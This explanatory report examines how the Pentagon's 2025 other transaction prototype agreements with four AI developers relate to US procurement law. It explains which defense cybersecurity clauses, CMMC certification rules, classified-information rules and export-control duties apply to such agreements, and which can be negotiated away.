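# Security Terms in the Pentagon's Other Transaction Agreements with AI Developers

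## What is an other transaction agreement?

An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement between a US government agency and an outside party that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. An agency can sign one only if Congress has specifically authorized it to. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) has that authority for research and prototypes, and commits about $18 billion a year through these agreements. In 2025 it signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

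An ordinary defense contract includes standard clauses, including ones on protecting government data and reporting cyber incidents. An other transaction agreement includes very few standard clauses, so the company has a security obligation only if the two sides wrote it into the agreement or another law imposes it directly.

### A definition by exclusion

Federal law classifies most of the government's agreements with outside parties by purpose. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use. A grant supports a public purpose, such as university research, with little agency involvement. A cooperative agreement also supports a public purpose, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. An "other transaction" is an agreement that fits none of these categories. The *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), a handbook for Pentagon officials from the Office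 of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, also excludes cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company do joint research.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (the acquisition regulation, or FAR) is the general rulebook for US government contracts. It contains procedures for officials to follow and clauses for them to insert in contracts. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (the defense supplement, or DFARS) contains the Pentagon's additions. Both govern procurement contracts, so neither applies to other transaction agreements, which are not procurement contracts.

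The parties negotiate the terms instead of taking them from the rulebook. They start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An agreements officer, who can negotiate, sign, administer and end the agreement, decides which terms the government needs. GAO thinks this freedom may attract companies that would otherwise avoid defense work, but it also warns of less accountability and transparency.

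Other transaction agreements are exempt from the acquisition rules but not from the law in general. The *Other Transactions Guide* tells officials to assume they may do whatever serves the government's interest unless a law, regulation or executive order prohibits it. Congress has also explicitly applied some procurement rules to these agreements. Prototype agreements fall under the federal law on procurement integrity, which restricts the disclosure of bids and evaluations, and most agreements above $5 million must give congressional auditors access to records. DoD Instruction 5000.02, the Pentagon's own instruction on running acquisition programs, can also apply, depending on the management pathway a program follows rather than the kind of agreement that funds it.

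### Research, prototype and production agreements

The Pentagon signs three types of other transaction agreement. Research agreements, under section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code, pay for basic, applied and advanced research, often on technology with both civilian and military uses. Prototype agreements, under section 4022, pay a company to build or test something for defense purposes. Follow-on production agreements, under section 4022(f), move a successful prototype into wider use. The Pentagon can also use an ordinary contract for production, in which case the standard clauses apply again.

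For software, a prototype and a production version can differ little. The *Other Transactions Guide* describes a case from the Air Force's air operations centers, where staff had scheduled aerial refueling on a handwritten whiteboard. A web application replaced the whiteboard and saved about $200,000 of fuel a day. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, arranged a prototype agreement to build software applications for the centers, awarded 129 days after the proposal. In May 2018 the Air Force followed it with a production agreement, which paid for platform licenses and spread the same way of working to more software teams. Production here meant more users and continued access rather than manufacturing, and it would probably mean much the same for an AI model that a company already sells.

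Production agreements can also be very large. GAO describes a ten-year agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for the Army to buy augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft. The Army later scaled the program back and had committed about $1.4 billion to it by April 2025.

### What section 4022 requires

The Pentagon made its 2025 AI awards under section 4022 of title 10, whose heading is *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The law gives this authority to the directors of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Defense Innovation Unit, the secretaries of the military departments, and any other official the Secretary of Defense designates.

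The project must be "directly relevant" either to the mission effectiveness of Defense Department personnel or to improving equipment and systems that the armed forces use or plan to acquire. Until 2022, the first test referred to military personnel. It now also covers the department's civilian staff, so a tool for office work can qualify.

"Prototype project" is broader than the everyday sense of prototype. Since 2022 the statute has listed what the term includes:

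- a proof of concept, a model or a process, including a business process
- reverse engineering to deal with obsolete parts
- a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes
- agile development, meaning software work in short cycles
- the creation, design, development or demonstration of operational utility

The third item is the important one for AI because it means that testing an existing commercial model on a military task counts as a prototype project.

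Subsection (d) then sets four conditions, of which an agreement has to meet only one:

- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent"
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors
- sources outside the federal government pay at least one third of the total cost
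- the agency's senior procurement executive, its top purchasing official, finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement

Another section of title 10 defines a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly, as a company that has not in the past year performed a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, the detailed bookkeeping rules for large government contractors. The term has little to do with size, so a very large company that sells mostly on commercial terms can qualify. GAO lists Microsoft, with $1.7 billion in other transaction money over fiscal years 2021 to 2024, as a nontraditional contractor. About 94 percent of the Pentagon's spending on these agreements in that period went to agreements that recorded significant nontraditional participation, so agreements usually qualify under the first condition.

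A nontraditional AI developer that supplies the model itself is a significant participant under any interpretation, so it need not share the cost. If a company relied on the one-third rule instead and the Pentagon paid $200 million, outside sources would have to pay at least $100 million.

Larger agreements also need a senior official's written determination. The amounts in the statute refer to what the Pentagon expects to pay, including all options.

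| Agreement and expected cost | Who decides | What the official must find, besides compliance with subsection (d) | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special determination | Nothing further | None |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | The power is essential to the success of the prototype project | None |
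| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | The power is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A "covered official", such as a service acquisition executive or one of two under secretaries | The power is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of use |

At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director makes the determination for prototypes in both upper bands. Officials who decide on prototypes may not delegate the decision.

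An agreement with a $200 million ceiling belongs in the second row. The test is strictly expected cost, but a ceiling that includes every option is the natural figure to use. The head of the contracting activity, who runs a whole purchasing organization within the department, must find in writing that the agreement will meet one of the four conditions and that using the power is essential to the project's success. No one has to notify Congress in advance. The department should also have chosen the parties by competition "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows exceptions.

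These findings cover who takes part, who pays and why an ordinary contract would not work. None concerns security, so an official can make them all without considering where the company stores government data or which of its employees can access it.

If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award production work to the same company without a new competition, provided it originally chose that company competitively. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 removed the requirement to announce the possibility of production at the outset, but the *Other Transactions Guide* still recommends doing so. A $200 million production award has stricter requirements than a $200 million prototype, since a covered official must justify it on the basis of critical national security objectives and inform the congressional defense committees.

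### Have the thresholds changed?

Congress set the dollar amounts in 2017 by doubling the earlier ones, $50 million and $250 million, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, an unofficial copy of the statute. A $200 million agreement would have fallen in the middle band under either set.

The more relevant change came in December 2024, when Congress lowered the rank of the official who must approve a prototype in the middle band. Approval used to require the agency's senior procurement executive, but the head of a contracting activity can now give it. This looser rule applied to the 2025 AI awards.

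Congress did not change the thresholds in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The act's only amendment to the text of section 4022 corrected the spelling of "Undersecretary". PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a September 2026 copy of the code, still has the $100 million and $500 million limits. Field (2025) reports in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* that negotiators dropped proposals for a broad expansion of other transaction authority and a new definition of nontraditional contractors.

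Accounts differ on that last point. *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026) describes section 821 of the same act as letting companies with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts keep nontraditional status if certain research and bidding costs stay below $1.1 million. The two accounts may be describing different provisions. The difference affects who can use the first of the four conditions, but it doesn't affect the dollar thresholds.

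The fiscal 2027 defense authorization act had not become law by early December 2026. The House version is H.R. 8800 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA Resources*), and the Senate version is S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Field (2026) compared the two in July in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The proposals included new criteria for choosing prototype projects (performance, speed and fit with the capability the military needs) and a rule that the Pentagon report other transactions publicly in the same way as contracts. A House provision would amend "certain acquisition thresholds", but Field does not mention the section 4022 limits among them.

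### From NASA to a default for software

Congress gave NASA the power to make other transaction agreements in 1958 and gave DARPA a version for research in 1989. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1994 extended DARPA's power to prototypes, and Congress made the prototype power permanent in 2015.

GAO found that the Pentagon's commitments through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototype agreements accounted for more than $16 billion of the 2024 total. About half of the prototype money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are standing groups of companies and universities that compete among themselves for projects. The best available figure for fiscal 2025 comes from the data vendor GovSpend, whose *Other Transactions (OTs)* puts defense spending on other transactions at $17.9 billion,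 slightly below its 2024 figure of $18.2 billion.

In a memorandum of March 6, 2025, "Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to develop software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software quickly and in small steps. He made other transactions the default form of award on that pathway. He also made the default way of inviting offers the commercial solutions opening, in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose commercial answers. An executive order of April 9, 2025, added a general preference for other transactions across defense buying.

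The memorandum's early effect on volume was small. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* counted 2,069 awards and modifications in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, the first full quarter after the memorandum, against 1,979 in the same quarter a year earlier. Over the whole year, the number of agreements for information technology rose by 207 to 2,797 while total spending dipped, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), so the average agreement was smaller.

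A memorandum cannot widen a statute, however. In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, Kwastel and Murphy (2026) point out that the law still requires research or a prototype, even when the Pentagon only wants to buy a finished commercial product. They want Congress to add a separate power for such purchases. They also identify a legal risk in the Pentagon's own regulation, part 3 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is narrower than the statute because it allows prototype agreements only for projects directly relevant to weapons or weapons systems. In *Telesto Group v. United States* (2025), a dispute over an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims remarked in a footnote that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded if the losing company had raised it. A prototype agreement for an AI assistant for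 office staff would seem open to the same objection.

### Classes of information and cloud impact levels

How much protection an agreement needs depends mainly on what information the company will handle, which falls into three broad classes. Public information is anything the government has released or could release freely. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law or government-wide policy requires to be protected, such as export-controlled technical data and medical records. Classified information is material whose disclosure could damage national security, and it is graded confidential, secret or top secret.

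The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network and computing agency, administers a scale of impact levels that matches cloud services to these classes. A service at level 2 may hold public information and other unclassified data that needs no special control. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and for unclassified systems that serve national security functions. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. The Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels, and the scale does not cover top secret material.

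An impact level is a grade for a cloud service and the data in it, not for the company whose software runs there. A developer can offer its model through another firm's level 6 cloud even if its own offices and training clusters have no impact level.

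## Which security clauses would an ordinary defense contract carry?

The standard clauses in an ordinary contract depend on the kind of purchase, and many security clauses take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the company receives controlled unclassified information. The absence of a security clause from a prototype agreement therefore matters only if a comparable contract would have included it and the work would have triggered it.

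The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies to protect sensitive unclassified information on their systems and to report breaches. Other clauses cover proof of compliance, cloud services, publicity and classified work, and some bar certain suppliers.

### What triggers DFARS 252.204-7012

Contracting officers must insert the clause in every contract except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. This instruction is now in the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July 2026 memorandum that temporarily replaces part of the defense supplement. But most of the clause's duties apply only if the company handles covered defense information.

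The Department of Defense clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) defines covered defense information by two tests. It must be controlled unclassified information, such as restricted technical information with a military or space use, and it must be linked to the contract. To meet the second test, either the Pentagon supplied the information and identified it as protected, or the company collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it to do the work.

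The last alternative does not mention marking, so under that wording a company that produces controlled technical data during a project has to protect it even if no official labeled it. When the Pentagon asked industry about its cybersecurity rules in 2026, respondents often said they were unsure what they had to protect, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security vendor Hive Systems.

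If an AI developer tested its model on maintenance manuals for a fighter aircraft, the manuals would probably be controlled technical information, and the clause would then cover any company system that stored them. If the developer ran the same test on published regulations, the contract would still include the clause, but its main duties would not apply.

### Which systems it covers, and the security standard

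The clause applies to unclassified systems that a contractor owns, or that someone operates by or for it, and that process, store or transmit covered defense information. The rest of the company's network is outside the clause unless an incident investigation leads there. The required standard depends on what the system is for:

- **The company's own internal system:** the company must meet NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting controlled unclassified information on systems outside the government, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
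- **An outside cloud provider that holds the information for the company:** the provider must meet requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. It must also comply with the clause's rules on incidents.
- **A cloud service that the company runs on the government's behalf:** the separate cloud clause, 252.239-7010, sets the requirements.
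- **Any other IT system run on the government's behalf:** the requirements are whatever the rest of the contract specifies.

An AI developer could easily have systems in more than one of these groups. If its engineers kept military test data on company laptops, the laptops would have to meet NIST SP 800-171. If the developer also hosted a model for military users, the cloud clause would cover that service.

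Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 contains 110 requirements for areas such as access control and incident response. The clause refers to the revision in effect when the Pentagon invites offers, unless the contracting officer authorizes another. NIST published Revision 3 in 2024, but the Pentagon has kept companies on Revision 2, and the July 2026 memorandum confirms that baseline.

A company can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to rule that one of the standard's 110 requirements does not apply to it, or that an alternative measure is equally effective. The company must add further measures where it reasonably determines that they are needed to address a particular risk.

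### What a company must do after a cyber incident

The clause defines a cyber incident broadly. The term includes any action through a computer network that compromises a system or its information, or that has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. A company does not need proof of theft before its duties begin. Once it discovers an incident that affects a covered system or the protected information on it, the company must:

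1. Look for evidence that someone compromised protected information, and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. The review extends to other systems on the network that the intruder may have reached.
2. Report the incident through a Pentagon website within 72 hours of discovery.
3. Send any malicious software it isolates to the DoD Cyber Crime Center.
4. Preserve images of all known affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data and records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report. The Pentagon can use that time to request the material or decline it.
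5. Give the Pentagon any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis, if it asks.

The 72-hour reporting period starts when a company discovers a breach, so a company that fails to notice one for months has no deadline until it does. The reporting duty also covers incidents that impair "operationally critical support", meaning services, such as airlift, that the government has designated as essential to deploying forces.

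The rules are meant to reduce companies' reasons for not reporting incidents. Under the Department of War's memorandum, an incident report is not by itself evidence that a company had inadequate security, and the contracting officer must consult a cybersecurity office before judging compliance. The government must also protect the trade secrets and other proprietary information it receives, but it may share them outside the department for certain purposes, including counterintelligence and helping other organizations that the incident may affect.

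### Subcontractors and off-the-shelf products

A contractor must include the clause, unchanged except for the parties' names, in any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support. This requirement, known as flow-down, also covers subcontracts for commercial products and services, so for an AI developer it could apply to a cloud host or a data-labeling firm. Subcontractors report incidents directly to the Pentagon and pass the report number through any higher-tier subcontractors to the prime contractor.

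The exception for off-the-shelf items is narrow. The acquisition regulation defines such an item as a commercial "item of supply" that a company sells in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace and offers to the government without modification. The exception applies only if the whole purchase consists of such items. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that introduced the current certification clause, confirms that its similar exception covers only awards "exclusively" for off-the-shelf items.

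A license for standard office software easily fits the definition. A model that a developer has fine-tuned for military users probably does not, because fine-tuning modifies the product. Even an unmodified AI service might not fit, because access to a model on the developer's own servers may not be an item of supply.

### CMMC and the suspension of its second phase

Under clause 252.204-7012, a company can promise to meet NIST SP 800-171 without anyone checking that it does. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2020 to ensure that defense companies comply with the cybersecurity requirements. The contract clause that enforces CMMC, 252.204-7021, took effect in its current form on November 10, 2025.

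The program office that wants the work decides which CMMC level the company needs. The contracting officer then checks a Pentagon database and may not award the contract unless the company has a current status at that level. The requirement covers every company system that will handle controlled unclassified information or federal contract information for the contract. Federal contract information is the wider category and includes nearly all nonpublic information that the government provides, or that the company generates for it, under a contract.

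| CMMC level | Who assesses the company | Requirements | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The company, every year | 15 basic safeguards | In force |
| Level 2, self-assessment | The company, every three years | 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | In force |
| Level 2, third-party | An approved private assessment organization | The same 110 | Suspended |
| Level 3 | A Pentagon assessment center | The 110 plus selected enhanced requirements | Suspended |

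A company at any level must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company with certain gaps at level 2 can hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it closes them, and can win a contract during that time.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases. The first relied mainly on self-assessment, and the second, due on November 10, 2026, would have expanded third-party assessments. Level 3 reviews would have followed in November 2027 and full application in November 2028, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But assessors were scarce, and CSIS counts only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025.

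On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. Contracting officers had to remove third-party and level 3 requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable. They must also amend existing contracts before the next option or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

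The suspension left the underlying security duties in place. According to the Department of War's summary of the program, updated after the announcement, contractors must still conduct self-assessments and comply with 252.204-7012. The department also kept "select government-led assessments" under a separate clause, 252.240-7997, and government personnel carry out the most thorough kind. A company can still face an outside inspection, but it no longer needs to pass one before it wins a contract.

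A task force had 60 days to review the program. In September, Davies told reporters that officials were still reviewing industry's comments, according to DefenseScoop. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists the options as clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of controlled information, credit for work under other security frameworks, a move toward Revision 3 of the standard, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had not approved any of them by October 30, 2026.

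The consultation responses also weaken the official case for the pause. Internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Some respondents complained about the price of third-party assessments, but many pointed to software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Those are largely costs of complying with NIST SP 800-171, which companies with the clause have had to follow since the end of 2017. The suspension saves them the assessor's fee, but they still have to pay most of the other costs.

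The four AI developers received their prototype agreements in June and July 2025, several months before the current CMMC clause took effect. An ordinary contract signed that summer would normally have contained 252.204-7012 but no CMMC level. If the original agreements had no CMMC level either, that would not show they were looser than an ordinary contract of the same date.

### The other security clauses

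The cloud clause, 252.239-7010, applies when a company provides cloud computing to the Pentagon. The company must maintain the safeguards that the Pentagon's cloud security guide sets for the service's impact level. It must normally keep government data in the United States, and it may use the data only for the purposes of the contract. For an AI service, the limit on data use could matter more than any technical control, because a developer might want to train models on what military users type.

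Clause 252.204-7000 requires a company to get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing unclassified information about the contract to outsiders. Officials include it when the company will see or generate unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. The main exceptions are information that was already public and results of fundamental research.

The basic safeguarding clause, FAR 52.204-21, protects federal contract information, including material not sensitive enough to be controlled unclassified information. Its 15 requirements are simple measures such as limiting access to authorized users and scanning for malicious software. A company checks the same 15 requirements at CMMC level 1.

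For classified work, FAR 52.204-2 obliges the company to follow the government's industrial security rules, which also bind cleared companies independently of the clause.

Several more clauses deal with suppliers:

- **Telecommunications (252.204-7018):** for nuclear deterrence and homeland defense missions, this clause bars systems that depend on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also covers equipment from other firms that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese or Russian government. The acquisition regulation has a wider ban of its own.
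- **Chinese military companies (252.240-7007):** since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not award a new contract to a listed Chinese military company that operates in the United States, or to a company under its control. Components are exempt. A related rule bars firms that hire lobbyists who also work for listed companies, although a court order of July 2026 temporarily exempts Alibaba from it.
- **Supply chain risk (252.239-7018):** this clause applies to information technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for command and control. The company must reduce the risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts the product. In buying such technology, the Secretary of Defense or a military department's secretary can also exclude a supplier as a risk. If the official withholds the reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the decision through a bid protest.

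For each clause, the table shows what the Pentagon would lose if an agreement left it out and neither the negotiated terms nor another law replaced it.

| Clause | The company's main duty | What is lost if nothing replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Protect covered defense information, report incidents within 72 hours, preserve evidence, bind subcontractors | The security standard, the reporting deadline, the Pentagon's right to evidence, and any matching duties on subcontractors |
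| DFARS 252.240-7997 | Give government assessors access | The right to inspect the company's security against NIST SP 800-171 |
| DFARS 252.204-7021 (CMMC) | Hold a current status and affirm compliance each year | The check before award, and a yearly statement from a named official |
| DFARS 252.239-7010 (cloud) | Secure the cloud service, keep data in the country, use it only for the contract | Limits on where government data is and what the provider does with it |
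| DFARS 252.204-7000 | Get approval before disclosing contract information | The Pentagon's control over publicity and publication |
| FAR 52.204-21 | Apply 15 basic safeguards | The minimum protection for less sensitive nonpublic information |
| FAR 52.204-2 | Follow the industrial security rules | The contractual route to those rules |
| Supplier clauses | Avoid barred sources, disclose or reduce supplier risks | The company's own promise to check, although some of the bans are statutory |

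Nearly all these duties protect the government's information or systems. None of the clauses mentions model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so 252.204-7012 would cover a developer's weights only if they met the definition of covered defense information.

### The 2026 reorganization

Anyone comparing an agreement with the standard clauses also has to account for new clause numbers. In December 2025, the Pentagon issued temporary replacements for more than half the parts of the defense supplement, most of them effective February 1, 2026. The replacements followed a government-wide effort to shorten the acquisition regulation. *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, an analysis by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, describes the effect on companies' cybersecurity duties as minimal.

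The instructions for using 252.204-7012 and the CMMC clause moved from part 204 of the supplement to a new part 240, but both clauses kept their numbers. The assessment clause, formerly 252.204-7020, became 252.240-7997. The Pentagon deleted 252.204-7019, a notice about having a current assessment, because CMMC now covers that subject. In the acquisition regulation, the basic safeguarding clause changed from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93 but kept the same 15 requirements.

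These changes are in memoranda, not the codified rules, and MSLaw expects formal rulemaking to take a few years. Until then, both old and new clause numbers will be in use. An agreement from 2025 that cites FAR 52.204-21 imposes the same safeguards as a contract from late 2026 that cites 52.240-93.

### The fair comparison with a commercial contract

An ordinary Pentagon contract for a chatbot or a general-purpose model would probably not have carried the full set of defense clauses. The Pentagon could have used the simpler procedures for commercial products and services in part 12 of the acquisition regulation. These contracts omit many standard clauses, particularly on accounting and pricing, so a long list of clauses missing from a prototype agreement can exaggerate how much it differs from an ordinary contract.

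The difference is smaller for security clauses. In its memorandum, the Department of War tells officials to use 252.204-7012, the assessment clause and the supplier clauses in commercial purchases too. It also tells them to use the CMMC clause in those purchases when the program office requires a CMMC level. The instruction for the disclosure clause, 252.204-7000, does not mention commercial purchases, which suggests that an ordinary commercial contract would not include it.

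The right comparison depends on what the Pentagon would otherwise have bought. An ordinary contract for only unmodified, off-the-shelf software would not have contained the main cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, either. A contract for a commercial AI service adapted to military work would have contained that clause, but perhaps not the limit on disclosure. The second case seems closer to the 2025 awards, because a prototype project for an existing product involves piloting it or applying it in a new way.

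### When production brings the clauses back

A successful prototype can lead to a production award, which the U.S. Code defines to include sustaining the results or putting them into "continued or expanded use". Section 4022(f)(5) of title 10 lets the Pentagon choose the legal form of the award, and the choice determines whether the standard clauses return:

- **A production agreement under the same power as the prototype:** the standard clauses stay out unless the parties negotiate them in.
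- **An ordinary procurement contract:** the clauses return, though only those that the rules prescribe for that kind of purchase. The statute still refers here to chapter 137 of title 10, which Congress has since repealed and replaced with provisions elsewhere in the title.
- **Special procedures and terms that the Secretary of Defense sets by regulation:** the result depends on what the regulation requires.

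The provision does not require a security test. Officials may keep a model outside the standard clauses even after it has spread from a small trial to hundreds of thousands of users, provided they can make the other findings required for a production award of that size. Since December 2024, the statute has also expressly allowed several separate production awards from one prototype. The Pentagon could therefore buy licenses under an ordinary contract while further development continued under another agreement, which would give the same company two sets of security duties.

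An ordinary production contract could apply to information from the prototype phase, although it would not change the prototype agreement. Covered defense information includes any protected information that the company uses or stores to perform the new contract. A developer that kept controlled test data on a weakly protected system would have to secure that system or stop using it for the work.

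The change could also be abrupt. If the program office asked for CMMC level 2, the developer would need to assess itself against all 110 requirements before the award, with at most 180 days to close any permitted gaps. That would give a company that had negotiated lighter terms for its prototype a reason to ask for a new other transaction agreement instead, and officials in a hurry to expand access a reason to agree.

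## Which security duties apply whatever the agreement says?

An AI developer that works only under other transaction agreements can avoid the standard clauses, but it must still obey federal security law. If the work requires classified information, the government's industrial security rules apply in full. Export law limits which employees may see military technical data. Protection for controlled unclassified information is much less certain, because the federal rule binds agencies and applies to companies mainly through their agreements.

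### The procurement-only test

Under the *Other Transactions Guide* from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, a law, regulation or policy that applies solely to procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements does not apply to an other transaction agreement. Laws unrelated to the process of buying or funding still apply. The guide's examples include security, export control and criminal law.

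The test is easy to apply to the acquisition regulation, which covers only procurement contracts. It is harder with a statute that uses a general word such as "contract", because an other transaction agreement is still a contract in the ordinary legal sense, and either side can enforce it.

Reynolds, Capito and Bell (2020), in *How Chinese Telecom Ban Should Affect Prototype 'Other Transactions'*, explain how to decide whether a statute applies to prototype agreements. The lawyers start with the plain words of the statute. If those are unclear, they look at its place in the US Code and its legislative history. They conclude that the Anti-Kickback Act applies because it covers any "contract or contractual action" to obtain goods or services and is outside the part of the code on procurement policy. They conclude that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply because it covers only certain kinds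 of contract, such as those for the procurement of property or services.

Their method draws on a 1996 Pentagon memorandum and a 2000 American Bar Association paper, and they knew of no court that had tested either. The guide is not binding law. Its 2018 version carried a warning that it "is not a formal policy statement", according to Law360's *DOD's New Rules Of The Road For 'Other Transactions'* (2018). Kwastel and Murphy think any direction beyond the statutes should remain nonbinding guidance. The test is therefore a good starting point, but whether a duty applies regardless of the agreement depends on the wording of the law behind it.

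### Classified information

The National Industrial Security Program protects classified information that the government shares with companies or that companies produce for it. The program's rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR part 117.

The security rules in part 117 apply to more than procurement contracts. A "classified contract" is any "contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires access to classified information, and the rules also cover bidding and negotiation. "Access" means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of the information, so an engineer who maintains a model on a secret network could have access without opening a document.

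An agreements officer cannot negotiate these duties away. A company that wants relief from one must explain why compliance is impractical, propose alternative measures and wait for approval from the agency that oversees its security. For Pentagon work, that agency is the Department of Defense, whose Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency administers the program. But a prototype project that involves no classified information does not trigger the program, even if the award is worth $200 million.

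**Facility clearance.** A company and its employees may not have access to classified information until the government grants the company a facility clearance. A company cannot apply for its own. A government purchasing office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so as early as the bidding stage. To qualify, a company must:

- exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories
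- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct
- have a senior manager, a facility security officer and an insider-threat official who all hold clearances
- be free of foreign control or influence that would make access inconsistent with the national interest

A company's clearance does not by itself allow it to store classified material, which requires a separate approval. The clearance must also be at least as high as any subcontractor's. If a developer signed a prototype agreement and left all the classified work to a cloud company, the developer would still need a clearance at least as high as the cloud company's.

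An employee may have access to classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they have a need to know the particular information. The company may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees it needs, not to build up a reserve of cleared staff. The government can grant temporary eligibility while an investigation continues, normally for no more than a year.

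Employees who are not US citizens can receive only a limited access authorization, and only in rare cases. A specific government contract must urgently need the person's unusual skills, and there must be no readily available citizen who has or could get a clearance. Even then, the authorization does not cover top secret or intelligence information.

**Foreign ownership, control or influence.** The government looks for any foreign interest with the power to affect a company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from loans, contracts or dependence on foreign income as well as from ownership. The company declares its foreign interests on a standard form, SF 328, and must report material changes.

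A company with foreign investors can still qualify for a security clearance. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified information may be enough. A larger stake can require outside directors, a security committee of the board and separate communications networks. A company seeking its first clearance cannot get access to classified information until the necessary measures are in place. An AI developer that raised money abroad may therefore have to change its governance before it does classified work, even if its agreement does not mention investors.

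A cleared company must run an insider-threat program to gather and report signs that someone with access might misuse it. Cleared employees need insider-threat training before they see classified information and every year afterward. The company must also report adverse information about cleared employees and suspicious attempts to get information from them. If it learns of possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, it must promptly send a written report to the FBI.

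### How a company learns what is classified

The purchasing office issues a contract security classification specification, usually on DD Form 254, to identify the specific elements of classified information that need protection, because the program's general rules cannot specify these for each project. A prototype agreement can use an equivalent document instead of the Pentagon's standard form.

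A company that receives classified work without this guidance must notify the purchasing office and, if it gets no answer, the agency that oversees its security. When the work ends, the company must return government information. The company may keep copies for two years unless the purchasing office objects, and the specification remains in force during that time.

Regulation requires developers to protect classified information, but officials have to specify on DD Form 254 what counts as classified in each project. This makes the distinction between fixed and negotiated duties less sharp. If the form is vague, a developer's engineers may not know whether, for example, a model's error rate on a military task is classified.

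A cleared company also has contractual security duties outside its prototype agreement, under DD Form 441, a separate security agreement between the company and the Department of Defense. The *Other Transactions Guide* requires officials to follow both part 117 and DD Form 441 when an other transaction agreement involves classified information.

### Export-controlled technical data

US export law can apply even when data never leaves the country. A transfer of controlled articles, services or related data to a foreign person is an export, even if that person is in the company's US office. Two sets of regulations cover most of these transfers. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items and technical data. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many products with both civilian and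 military uses.

Export control laws apply with or without a Pentagon contract. Reynolds and colleagues include the arms regulations among the general laws that still govern other transaction agreements. The *Other Transactions Guide* warns officials that security or export controls may limit or prohibit foreign participation.

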